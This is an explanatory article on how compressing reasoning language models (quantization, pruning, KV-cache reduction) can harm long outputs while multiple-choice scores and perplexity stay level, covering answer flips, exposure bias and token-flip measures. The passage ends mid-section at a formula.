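# Why standard benchmark scores can hide damage to the long outputs of compressed reasoning models

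## How are reasoning models compressed, and how is the result usually tested?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Examples are DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the "thinking" versions of Alibaba's Qwen3. The extra writing improves accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, programming and science, but it makes these models expensive to run. Developers therefore compress them by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, deleting some of its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), or shrinking the memory it keeps of earlier text. To check for damage, they usually run the compressed and original models on the same standard benchmarks and compare the scores. Many of those benchmarks require the model to write little or nothing.

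### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step, as Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* explains, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random, weighted by probability (sampling). A setting called temperature controls how often sampling picks less probable tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so each token the model writes becomes part of the input for all the later ones.

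A reasoning model first writes a reasoning trace, also called the chain of thought, in which it breaks the problem down, tries steps, checks them and sometimes takes back an earlier conclusion. It then gives a final answer, which is often a line or two. Benchmarks normally score only the final answer.

Testers also have to set a token budget, the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. If the trace uses up the whole budget, the model gives no final answer and the question is marked wrong, however good the reasoning was. Budgets vary widely. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) allowed 32,768 tokens per question, while *Hold Onto That Thought* (Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues, 2025) allowed 2,048.

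### Fewer bits per number

In *GPTQ*, Frantar, Ashkboos and colleagues (2022) report that a model with 175 billion weights takes up 326 GB of memory in the usual 16-bit format. The hardware has to fetch the weights from memory to produce each token, and the model's speed depends more on this fetching than on the arithmetic. Storing the weights of OPT-175B with 3 bits each let the model fit on one 80 GB graphics processor instead of the five needed at 16 bits. On a cheaper type of processor, the time per token fell from 589 to 130 milliseconds. The total time saved is smaller if the compressed model writes more tokens than the original.

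Storing numbers with fewer bits is called quantization. The common form, uniform quantization, lays an evenly spaced grid over the range of the weights and moves each weight to the nearest grid point. With *b* bits there are 2^b grid points and so 2^b − 1 gaps between them, which gives the step size that Liu, Sun and colleagues use:

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

If a set of weights runs from −0.8 to 0.7, four bits divide that range into 15 steps of 0.1, three bits into 7 steps of about 0.21, and two bits into 3 steps of 0.5. Rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so the largest possible error is 0.05 at 4 bits, about 0.11 at 3 bits and 0.25 at 2 bits. A weight of 0.33, for example, becomes 0.30 at 4 bits, 0.27 at 3 bits and 0.20 at 2 bits. At 8 bits the step would be only about 0.006, so 8-bit storage changes the weights much less than anything below 4 bits.

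One unusually large weight can make the grid too coarse for all the others. If the top weight in the example were 3.0 instead of 0.7, the 4-bit step would grow to about 0.25, larger than the 3-bit step was before. Most methods therefore compute a separate step for each small group of weights, typically 128 in a row. The extra information stored for each group adds about 0.15 bits per weight, by Frantar and colleagues' count.

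A shorthand gives the number of bits used for each type of value in the model. W stands for weights, A for activations (the intermediate values the model computes as it processes text) and KV for the stored memory of earlier tokens, described below. W4A16 means 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations, a popular setting because it shrinks the largest part of the model and leaves the rest unchanged. W8A8KV8 means 8 bits for all three. Some papers write INT4 or INT3 for the weights alone. The original model usually uses 16 bits throughout, in a format called BF16. A later section covers how much accuracy each setting loses on long reasoning, but as a rough guide, 4-bit weights tend to do little visible harm and 3-bit weights often do a lot.

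Most developers quantize after training has finished, because retraining a large model is expensive. The simplest method, round-to-nearest, only rounds each weight to the nearest available value, as in the example above. GPTQ (Frantar and colleagues) rounds the weights of each layer in sequence and adjusts the ones not yet rounded to compensate for the error so far. *AWQ* (Lin, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 1% of the weights, those multiplied by the largest activations, matter far more than the rest. Its method scales these weights up before rounding to reduce their relative error.

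GPTQ and AWQ both need calibration data, a small sample of text that the developer runs through the model to measure its typical activations. For GPTQ, the sample was 128 random passages of 2,048 tokens each from ordinary web pages. Such a sample may not resemble the model's later work. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, instead used mathematical reasoning traces written by the original model, after finding that the choice of calibration data affected both accuracy and output length.

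The alternative is quantization-aware training, which simulates the rounding during the original training or a further round, so that the weights can adjust to values where rounding does less harm. It takes more computing time, and rounding after training remains the common choice.

### Fewer weights, and a smaller memory

Pruning removes weights, often by setting them to zero. The share removed is called the sparsity. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) prunes each layer in one pass and adjusts the remaining weights so that the layer's output changes as little as possible. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes Wanda, a method that requires less computation. Wanda scores each weight by its size multiplied by the strength of the input it receives, then removes the lowest-scoring weights for each output without adjusting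 the rest. Both methods rely on calibration data, and Wanda's tests used the same 128 calibration passages as SparseGPT's.

Pruning methods differ in which weights they remove. Unstructured pruning removes the individual weights with the lowest importance scores, wherever they occur. The 2:4 pattern removes two of every four neighbouring weights, which lets some NVIDIA chips run the model faster. Structured pruning removes whole rows or columns, and depth pruning removes whole layers. These last two methods do more damage at a given sparsity (the share of weights removed), and developers often train the model further to repair it.

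The third target is the KV cache. A model uses all the earlier tokens when it writes a new one. To avoid repeating computation, the software stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. For OPT-175B, this cache took up about 9 GB at 2,048 tokens, compared with 63 GB for the 3-bit weights. The cache grows in proportion to the text, so it matters much more for a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning than for one that picks a multiple-choice answer. Developers either quantize the cache or evict tokens from it, using a rule to decide which ones still matter.

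### What the tests ask the model to write

Free text is hard to mark automatically because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain the widely used testing library lm-eval, write in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* that the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models. They describe turning the question into multiple choice as the most common way to avoid this problem in the literature. Multiple choice is also common in compression work. *The Benchmark Illusion* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) says that developers rely on standard multiple-choice benchmarks to show that a compressed model still performs as it did before compression.

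Multiple-choice benchmarks are often graded by option scoring, in which the model writes nothing. The test software feeds in the question, compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, and marks the question correct if the right answer has the highest probability. HellaSwag (choosing the sensible continuation of an everyday scene) and PIQA (physical common sense) are usually graded this way, and MMLU, a set of four-option questions across 57 subjects, often is too. The software may compare only the probabilities of the letters A to D, or it may add up the log-probabilities of every token in each full answer, sometimes dividing by length so that long answers are not penalized.

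In either case, a reasoning model takes the test without reasoning. *ShortOPD* (2026), a paper on repairing pruned models, describes switching thinking off and comparing the candidate letters straight after a fixed "ANSWER:" prefix. Hugging Face gives an example of how lenient this can be. The model's most probable next token is "Zygote", which is not one of the options, yet the question counts as right because the correct letter is more probable than the other three.

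Perplexity is the other test that needs no generated text. It measures how well a model predicts a fixed passage that somebody else wrote, and *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017) defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per word:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(word *i* given the words before it) )

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and lower is better. Frantar and colleagues call perplexity "a very stringent accuracy metric", and it does reveal crude damage. Rounding OPT-175B to 4 bits with round-to-nearest raised its perplexity on Wikipedia text from 8.34 to 10.54, while GPTQ raised it only to 8.37. But the test gives the model the true preceding text at every position, never the model's own output, so a bad prediction of word 50 has no effect on the prediction of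 word 51. Researchers call this set-up teacher forcing. They call it free-running generation when the model continues from its own output.

The papers that introduced the standard compression methods relied mostly on these two kinds of test. GPTQ reported perplexity and results on LAMBADA (predict the last word of a passage), ARC (school science questions) and PIQA. SparseGPT reported perplexity and accuracy on similar tasks. Sun and colleagues used perplexity and seven tasks from lm-eval, on which LLaMA-2-70B averaged 67.08% before Wanda removed half its weights and 67.03% afterwards. Lin and colleagues also included coding and mathematics. All four papers predate the current kind of reasoning model, so their tests were reasonable for the models they had.

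Tests that do require a written answer differ mainly in how long that answer is. GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, needs a short worked answer. The tests that need the longest answers are MATH-500 (competition-style problems of mixed difficulty), AIME (an American mathematics competition for strong school students), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming tasks, marked by running the code). Lian and colleagues recorded the length of two uncompressed Qwen3 models' reasoning traces on four of these tests.

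| Benchmark | Average trace, Qwen3-4B (tokens) | Average trace, Qwen3-30B (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,139 | 865 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 7,796 | 6,071 |
| LiveCodeBench | 13,459 | 15,374 |
| AIME 2025 | 21,307 | 18,587 |

The smaller model writes nearly nineteen times as much for an AIME problem as for a GSM8K problem. GSM8K outputs are short only by comparison, since a thousand tokens is several hundred words of working for a grade-school math problem.

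### The same benchmark, run differently

The same benchmark can be run as different kinds of test. Hugging Face ran the same MMLU questions through three pieces of test software. One compared the probabilities of the four answer letters, one had the model generate a letter, and one compared the probabilities of the full answers. Llama-65b scored 0.636, 0.637 and 0.488 respectively, and the ranking of the models also changed. Prompt wording alone can change scores by as much. Biderman and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored 50.1% on the harder part of ARC with one common prompt style and 72.4% with another.

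GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test, but testers of reasoning models generally let the model write at length and then take the letter it ends on. A GPQA score obtained this way belongs with the long-output tests, while one obtained by option scoring belongs with HellaSwag. Epoch AI's *why benchmarking is hard* lists the prompts and default temperatures that several testing libraries use for GPQA-Diamond, and both differ between libraries.

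The token budget can also affect a benchmark score. Uncompressed DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 94.6% on MATH-500 when Liu, Sun and colleagues gave it 32,768 tokens, and 47% when Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues gave it 2,048. The budget probably explains a good part of the gap, but it may not explain all of it, because the second run also used greedy decoding and samples of 100 questions. Outputs in that run averaged about 1,730 tokens, close enough to the limit to suggest that many were cut off before reaching an answer. Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues justify their limit partly by noting that average lengths stay below it, but the average can't exceed the limit when every output is capped there.

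When a developer reports that a 4-bit or half-pruned model has kept its HellaSwag accuracy and perplexity, those scores measure how well it predicts text that other people wrote. Its users, however, will have it generate thousands of tokens that build on one another. In at least one case, scores on the first kind of task were a poor guide to performance on the second. A pruned 8-billion-parameter model in *ShortOPD* averaged 69.4 on four multiple-choice benchmarks but only 16.2 on tasks where it had to generate the answer. That model was heavily pruned, though, and most compressed models in use have been compressed much less.

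## How can a benchmark score stay the same when the model has changed?

A short test can miss damage in three ways. It may supply the correct answer, so the model only has to rank it above a few alternatives. It may report only a total score, so questions the compressed model newly gets right offset those it newly gets wrong. If it measures perplexity, it averages over thousands of tokens, so slightly better predictions in many places can offset a few very bad ones.

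### The test supplies the answer

Option scoring compares only the listed answers, so it can miss even a large fall in the right answer's probability. Suppose the original model gives the right answer, A, a probability of 90%, and B, C and D 2% each. If compression cuts A to 4% and the others to 1% each, the model will nearly always write something other than one of these letters. But A is still more probable than B, C or D, so the score stays the same.

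In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention layers (the parts of a model that draw on earlier tokens) from Mistral-7B-Instruct. The model's MMLU score went from 62.1 to 62.0, and its average over five multiple-choice tests rose from 69.3 to 69.8. On five tasks where it had to write the answer, its average fell from 22.3 to 13.2. Its GSM8K score fell from 48.4 to 36.2, and its score on a set of short programming tasks fell from 13.8 to 0.4. The two groups of tests used different questions, though, so the written tasks may have been harder.

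Wen and colleagues dealt with this problem by asking the same questions in different formats. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on TyDiQA, a multilingual reading-comprehension set, with 200 questions in each of nine languages. They wanted many languages because pruning harms them unequally. Accuracy on written answers fell by 1.1 points in English and 21.3 in Swahili. Every prompt included a passage, so the model did not have to answer from memory alone.

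| Format | What the model gets | What the model does | Normalized drop after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open generation | Passage and question | Writes the answer | 0.21 |
| Candidates shown | The same, plus the correct answer and three wrong ones | Writes the answer | 0.10 |
| Option scoring | Passage and question | Writes nothing; the software compares the probabilities of the four answers | 0.05 |

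Because the formats start from very different scores, each drop is given as a fraction of the format's original accuracy above chance. Option scoring, for example, fell from 90.0% to 86.8%. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the model lost 3.2 of its 65 points above chance, or about 0.05.

The candidate list raised accuracy only when it contained the right answer, so the benefit came from seeing that answer rather than from seeing what an answer should look like. Accuracy was 46.9% with no candidates, 42.2% with only the three wrong ones, 32.1% with four unrelated ones, and 75.8% when the list included the correct answer.

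Wen and colleagues then looked at the questions the original model had answered correctly in both open generation and option scoring. For 12% of these in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali, the pruned model still picked the right answer from the options but no longer wrote it in open generation. It rarely failed in both formats.

One of the questions was "When were the Azores discovered?" The original model correctly wrote "Around 1427", but the pruned model wrote "the 15th century" and lost the point. The first token of the correct answer had dropped from most probable to third most probable, so under greedy decoding the pruned model started its answer differently. It kept the point in option scoring, where the software compared "Around 1427" with three wrong answers and the correct answer was still the most probable of the four. The wrong answers came from other questions in the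 set, so "the 15th century" was probably not among them.

The example also shows a weakness in the scoring, which accepted an answer only if it contained the reference wording. The pruned model's answer of "the 15th century" instead of 1427 was therefore marked wrong, though it was vague rather than false. Some of the measured loss may be a similar change in phrasing. A further test supports this. When the prompt included one worked example, the gap between the original and pruned models shrank from 23.5 points to 5.5 in Swahili and from 12.5 to 1.0 in Arabic. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the worked example may have helped partly by showing the expected style.

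Other checks suggest that the pruned model usually still ranked the right answer high, but no longer first. On questions where it could pick the answer but not write it, the first token of the correct answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of 151,936, compared with 17 on questions that the original model had already failed. Pruning lowered greedy accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the share of questions where at least one of ten randomly sampled answers was right fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. A user, however, normally gets one answer and can't tell which of ten would have been correct. Ten samples recovered 59% of the pruned model's failures in Swahili but only 12% in Bengali and Telugu, where pruning may have removed more of the knowledge.

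One objection is that the wrong options were too easy to reject. Wen and colleagues replaced them with the three other answers in the set spelled most like the correct one. Accuracy was lower overall but fell by about the same amount as with the original options, from 85.0% to 82.1%. The share of answers that the model could pick but not write was almost unchanged, at 26.5% compared with 27.2% before. This weakens the objection, but answers with similar spelling are not necessarily plausible, and a list that included "the 15th century" would have been a harder test.

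The effect also depends on the model. Among Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8-billion and 14-billion versions clearly lost more in open generation than in option scoring. Pruning hurt the smaller models' option scoring at least as much as their open generation, so an ordinary multiple-choice test would have detected the damage. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Phi-3-mini is smaller than Qwen3-8B but showed a larger effect. All these results come from heavy pruning, and milder compression may have much less effect.

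Wen and colleagues limited written answers to 32 tokens, so their experiment compares producing an answer with recognizing one, not long outputs with short ones. Some evidence suggests that output length alone does not determine whether the damage shows. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B and then trained it a little more to repair the join. Its MMLU score stayed roughly level until more than 40% of the layers were gone. The score also stayed roughly level when the model had to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, although it started much lower (about 43%, against 69%). But GSM8K scores fell as soon as any layers were removed, and so did scores on HellaSwag, where the model writes nothing.

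*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* takes this to mean that the deeper layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that removing a single layer could sharply reduce scores in mathematics and programming, while summaries held up well. But Llama-2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, so its written reasoning was far shorter than the traces of current reasoning models. The Llama-2 result does not rule out damage that appears only after many thousands of tokens.

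### Gains and losses cancel

Suppose the original model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After compression, four of those answers become wrong and four others become right.

| | Compressed model right | Compressed model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original model right | 56 | 4 |
| Original model wrong | 4 | 36 |

Both models score 60%, but eight results have changed. Each of the eight is an answer flip: a question marked right for the original model and wrong for the compressed one, or the reverse. The score depends on the difference between gains and losses, while the flip rate depends on their sum:

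change in accuracy = (gains − losses) / number of questions

flip rate = (gains + losses) / number of questions

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) uses a table of this kind to prove that equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal behaviour. Two models that each answer 60 out of 100 questions correctly might have as few as 20 correct answers in common.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) applied six quantization schemes to chat models from the Llama-2 and Yi families and ran seven standard tests. Accuracy mostly stayed within 2 percentage points of the original, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. That maximum comes from one of the worst cases, an 8-bit version of Llama-2-7B that also lost 2.4 points on MMLU. Gains and losses cancelled more clearly in a 4-bit GPTQ version of Llama-2-13B. Its MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.14 points while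 6.5% of its answers flipped, so about 3.3% went from right to wrong and about 3.2% from wrong to right.

The gains nearly match the losses, which is strange because randomly disturbing a model ought to lower its score. On a four-option question, a right answer can change to any of three wrong ones, but only one change can make a wrong answer right. Most of the models also start with more right answers than wrong ones, so they have more to lose.

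Dutta and colleagues explain this by the top margin, the gap in probability between the model's two most probable options. A small disturbance can reverse a narrow margin but not a wide one, and models tend to have narrower margins on the questions they get wrong. For Llama-2-70B on MMLU, the average margin was 0.76 on right answers and 0.43 on wrong ones. When they quantized this model to 4 bits, 5.0% of its right answers changed, compared with 13.2% of its wrong ones.

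These percentages nearly account for the change in score. Out of every 100 questions, the original model got about 63 right and 37 wrong. About 3.2 of the right answers became wrong. About 4.9 of the wrong answers changed, and about half of those became correct, for a gain of 2.4. Random changes would have corrected only a third of them, but the correct option is often the model's second choice. The gains offset most of the losses, leaving the score about 0.8 points lower.

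Later measurements fit this account. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined places in a text where the two most probable next tokens were nearly tied. Across 372 compressed or disturbed models, the change narrowed the gap about as often as it widened it. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (Blagojevich and Sunderland, 2026) tested Clef, a 27-billion-parameter Cloudflare model that only chooses from fixed lists of options. On 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version turned 436 right answers wrong and 430 wrong answers right, a net loss of six right answers. About 89% of its changed answers came from the 18% of questions where the original model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7.

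Gains and losses do not always cancel. A second 4-bit format changed 762 of Clef's answers from right to wrong and only 560 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 0.65 points. The two tend to cancel when compression acts like a small random disturbance on close decisions, but there is no reason to expect them to match when compression removes something the model needs.

Gains and losses can also cancel out in the total score when the model writes out its working. Dutta and colleagues ran GSM8K on an 8-bit version of Cohere's Command R+, which scored 69.522%, the same as the original. Yet 12.4% of the answers had flipped, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right.

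Many flips don't prove that a model is worse. In the 100-question example, a user loses four correct answers but gains four others. To find out whether flips go along with worse writing, Dutta and colleagues used MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations with two questions each, where GPT-4 marks the replies out of ten. Llama-2-70B's score fell from 7.43 to between 6.80 and 7.23, depending on the quantization scheme. Its score on the second question, which often asks the model to revise its first reply, fell more, from 7.35 to between 6.39 and 7.01.

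MT-Bench scores are noisy. One 8-bit scheme flipped only 0.26% of Llama-2-70B's MMLU answers, but the model's MT-Bench score still fell by 0.2 points. Llama-2-13B gained 0.35 points under another 8-bit scheme, which Dutta and colleagues attributed to inconsistent marking by GPT-4. A fall of 0.2 or 0.3 is therefore weak evidence of damage, although the largest fall, 0.63, is harder to dismiss.

Dutta and colleagues also read the replies and found problems in about 30 of them. When the prompt asked for books published after 1980, the 4-bit model included one from 1954. When it had to start every sentence with an A, it wrote disconnected sentences and capitalized the second word of each. They describe their reading as subjective, and they treat flips as a warning that the model's behaviour has changed, though it may not perform worse in a given use. Flips can also occur without compression.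 Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) found in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that 1.3% to 2.8% of results changed when they reran an uncompressed model or moved it to different software or hardware.

### Perplexity averages over tokens

Perplexity depends only on the average log-probability of the correct tokens, so very different sets of predictions can produce the same score. Suppose a passage has four tokens and the original model gives each a probability of 0.4, while the compressed model gives three of them 0.8 and the fourth 0.05. The four probabilities multiply to 0.0256 in both cases, so both models have a perplexity of 2.5. But the compressed model would almost certainly have written a different fourth token. If that token was a digit in a calculation, better predictions of the other three would not correct the error.

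Dutta and colleagues looked for this kind of cancelling in quantized versions of Llama-2-13B. On a Wikipedia text, the changes in each token's log-probability were spread fairly evenly on either side of zero. They then added random noise to an uncompressed model's log-probabilities. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 at every noise level, but the share of tokens that the model would have chosen correctly under greedy decoding fell from 61.3% with no noise to 58.2%, 42.5% and finally 21.5%. At the highest noise level, the model answered a request for a one-stanza poem with a rambling reply about a collection of haikus.

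This experiment makes perplexity seem less sensitive to changes in a model than it is. After noise is added to every log-probability, the probabilities no longer sum to one. Rescaling them to sum to one lowers the correct token's log-probability on average, which raises perplexity. Perplexity stayed at 5.70 throughout the experiment, which suggests that Dutta and colleagues did not rescale. A real quantized model always produces probabilities that sum to one, so its errors can't cancel as completely. Dutta and colleagues say it is unclear how accurately added noise represents compression.

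In practice, perplexity does reflect a good deal of damage, sometimes more than multiple-choice tests do. When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from a model and retrained it, its average prediction error on web text (the logarithm of its perplexity) rose steadily while its MMLU score stayed level. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, compared ways of storing activations with 4 or 6 bits. In 33 of 34 comparisons between two settings of the same model, the setting with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions.

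Perplexity was much less useful for predicting the size of the loss. At the best settings it rose by 6% to 16%, while accuracy on factual questions fell by 10% to 23%. The lost answers were mostly rare facts, which make up so little of ordinary text that they barely affect average perplexity. Each model also lost 3 to 17 times as many correct answers as it gained, so the losses did not cancel out.

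Two models with similar rises in perplexity can also lose very different amounts of ability. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) tested whether heavily quantized small models could still define rare words. In one pair, perplexity rose by just under 50% in both models, but one lost 3.6% of its definitions and the other lost 43.6%. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026) found that, on financial tasks, perplexity ranked compression methods correctly for classifying text but not for answering questions that involve numbers. GPTQ had better perplexity than AWQ but did worse on the numerical questions. A model pruned with Wanda kept much of its ability to classify text but lost most of its ability to work with numbers.

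## Why would damage grow with the length of the output?

Option scoring and perplexity test a model on supplied text, but a reasoning model has to continue text it wrote itself. If compression changes one token, the change can therefore affect everything the model writes afterward, and a longer output has more tokens that could change. But many changed tokens do no harm, so counting them isn't enough to predict how many answers will be wrong.

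### From a rounded weight to a different text

Rounding a weight introduces a small error, which passes through the layers every time the model computes a token. In *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) found that later layers can damp these errors, pass them on or amplify them, and that larger models amplify them less. The errors that reach the last layer slightly change the probabilities of the next token.

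Suppose the original model gives "so" a probability of 50% and "but" 46%, while the compressed model gives them 47% and 49%. Under greedy decoding, the original writes "so" and the compressed model writes "but". A token flip is a position where the two models' most probable tokens differ. Under sampling, either model could write either word, and compression only changes the odds.

As Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, once the compressed model chooses a different token from the original, every later prediction starts from a different text, and rounding errors continue to affect each prediction. Even a sensible alternative token can lead the model into text that the original would never have written.

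A model's text can change very early when its weights are stored at lower precision. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 150 GSM8K problems under greedy decoding, once with 8-bit weights and once with 4-bit weights. The 4-bit version first departed from the 8-bit text at a median of two tokens in. In one solution, both versions wrote "We are told that a candle", then the 8-bit version opened bold type with asterisks and the 4-bit version wrote "melts".

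### What teacher forcing misses

For example, a reference solution might calculate that 6 boxes of 14 pencils hold 84 pencils, and that giving away 20 leaves 64. A compressed model might predict 86 instead of 84 for the first result. Under teacher forcing, this counts as one wrong prediction. The test then supplies the correct 84, and the model easily predicts 64. In free-running generation, the same mistake makes the final answer wrong, because the model keeps its own 86, subtracts 20 correctly and answers 66.

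A model learns to predict the next token in texts from its training data, but in use it has to continue its own text, which may look different. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) explain in *Why Exposure Bias Matters* that errors can build on each other, because an odd token makes the text less familiar, which makes another odd token more likely. Chen and colleagues argue that quantization makes this worse because it leads the model into text that its training did not cover.

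Exposure bias can be measured by comparing the model's errors on its own text with its errors on the reference text. Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues (2026), in *DistillLens*, give a version for a "student" model and the "teacher" it should match. Here the student is the compressed model and the teacher is the original:

R(l) = Σ E[ log( p(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ], where **q** wrote the earlier tokens

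ε(l) = (1/l) × Σ E[ log( p(y_t | x, y_<t) / q(y_t | x, y_<t) ) ], where **p** wrote the earlier tokens

excess accumulated error = 100% × ( R(l) − l × ε(l) ) / ( l × ε(l) )

- *x* is the prompt, *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *y_<t* stands for all the tokens before it.
- *p* is the probability that the original model gives a token, and *q* is the probability that the compressed model gives it.
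- *l* is the length of the output, and each sum runs over positions 1 to *l*.
- E is an average over possible texts, with *y_t* always drawn from the original model's probabilities.
- R(l) is the total error when the compressed model continues its own text.
- ε(l) is the average error per token when it continues the original model's text, as under teacher forcing.

Suppose the error per token, ε, is 0.02 and the output has 1,000 tokens. Without any accumulation, the total error would be 20. If the measured total, R, is 30, the excess accumulated error is 50%. Perplexity reflects only ε, so it would be the same whether R was 20 or 200.

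Arora and colleagues took limits for R from research on imitation learning. If errors never build on each other, R is l × ε, which grows in proportion to length. In the worst case, R is l² × ε, which grows with the square of length. They tested a GPT-2 model with 117 million weights on Wikipedia passages of up to 512 tokens, using a further-trained GPT-2 as the reference. The excess was 61% with greedy decoding and 39% with ordinary sampling. The logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the average error per token, but only 0.40 with the free-running error per token.

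They describe the growth as nearly quadratic, but it was modest. The worst case at 512 tokens would be an excess of 51,100%, so 61% is much closer to no accumulation. GPT-2 is also far weaker than current models and was not trained to check its own work. More recently, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) reports that the gap between free-running and teacher-forced error widens with length in image-and-text models trained to imitate larger ones. None of these experiments used a compressed reasoning model.

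The measure is also an imperfect guide to lost answers, because it counts every disagreement with the original model, including harmless ones. It also relies on the original model's predictions, which may be unreliable on text that the model would not have written itself. *Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) calls this problem a "reversed exposure bias" and found that the teacher's predictions on the student's text also drifted further as the text got longer.

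### How many tokens change

Felicio studied how often compression changes the most probable token, which is an earlier step in this process. The study covered 802 compressed or deliberately disturbed copies of 19 models on five sets of text. The changes included quantization, pruning, layer removal, a quantized KV cache and random noise. Each copy predicted the same text as its original, so all measurements used teacher forcing.

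The study compared the rate of token flips with two measures of how far the probabilities had moved. With the sums running over every token *v* in the vocabulary, they are:

total variation = ½ × Σ | p(v) − q(v) |

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × log( p(v) / q(v) )

Total variation is the amount of probability that moves from some tokens to others. KL divergence is the average log-ratio of the two models' probabilities. The excess accumulated error is a sum of this same quantity. Developers usually report KL divergence, averaged over all positions in a text.

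Felicio found that the flip rate was close to total variation. The ratio of the two had a median of 1.05, and for 95% of the copies it was between 0.89 and 1.29. An average total variation of 0.03 therefore means that roughly 3% of tokens flip. The flip rate scaled with the square root of KL divergence, so cutting KL divergence to a quarter only halves the number of flips.

For small shifts in probability, the number of flipped tokens grows roughly in proportion to total variation, while KL divergence grows with its square. In the "so" and "but" example, compression moved 3 points of probability from one word to the other, which gives a total variation of 0.03 and a KL divergence of 0.0019. Moving 6 points would have doubled total variation to 0.06 but quadrupled KL divergence to 0.0075. Each point moved from the first word to the second narrows the gap between them by two points, so the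 token flips once the shift exceeds half the gap. The gap here was 4 points, so a shift of 3 was enough. Doubling a small shift roughly doubles the number of positions where the gap is small enough for the token to flip.

A developer's reported improvement in KL divergence can overstate the reduction in token flips. Felicio compared 4-bit versions of Gemma-3 with and without quantization-aware training. The training cut KL divergence to 29–57% of its previous level, but token flips only to 55–77%.

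Comparing average KL figures from different texts is also misleading, because flips depend on the square root of the KL divergence at each token, not on the root of the average. Suppose every token in text A has a KL divergence of 0.01, while in text B a quarter of the tokens have 0.04 and the rest have zero. Both texts average 0.01. But the square root averages 0.1 in text A and 0.05 in text B, so text B would have about half as many flips.

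In GSM8K solutions, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, while in ordinary prose it is more evenly spread. For a single model, changing only the text changed the number of flips per unit of root KL by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6. Felicio compared pairs of compressed models whose flip rates differed by at least 10%. When both figures came from the same original model and text, KL divergence ranked the pair wrongly in 0.2% of cases. Across different models and texts, the error rate was 10.8% for KL divergence and 1.3% for total variation.

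Both rules are approximate. The square-root relation underestimates flips when compression is severe, and total variation overestimated them by about 10% for one model, Mistral-Nemo, on programming text.

The study's analysis also covers token decisions but not how they affect final answers. In one of its examples, two pruned versions of Gemma-3-4B had the same KL divergence on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. But the version pruned by removing its smallest weights scored 33.3 points lower than the original, while the version pruned with Wanda scored 4.8 points higher.

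### The arithmetic of compounding

A simple calculation shows how quickly flips add up. If each token flips with probability *f*, independently of the others, the chance that an output of *n* tokens contains no flip is:

P(no flip) = (1 − f)^n

With thinking switched off, the uncompressed Qwen3 models that Chen and colleagues tested wrote about 130 tokens for a GSM8K problem and about 3,200 for a competition problem from AMC23. At a flip rate of 1% per token, 27% of 130-token outputs would contain no flip, compared with only about one in 90 trillion outputs of 3,200 tokens.

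Not every flip ruins the answer, since lightly compressed models can still solve competition mathematics problems. In Khan and colleagues' comparison, 3.79% of tokens flipped, and the 8-bit solutions averaged about 245 tokens, so a typical solution had about nine flips. By the formula, fewer than one solution in 10,000 would have had none. Yet accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 55.3%, so most flips must have been harmless or the model must have repaired them later.

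If each lost answer came from one fatal flip, the same figures suggest that about one flip in 60 was fatal. This estimate is rough because the sample was small, and the true loss could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 16.7 points. It also ignores wrong answers that became right.

It is therefore more useful to apply the formula to unrecoverable errors than to flips. If each token has a small probability *u* of starting an error that the model never repairs, the share of otherwise correct outputs that it loses is:

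loss = 1 − (1 − u)^n

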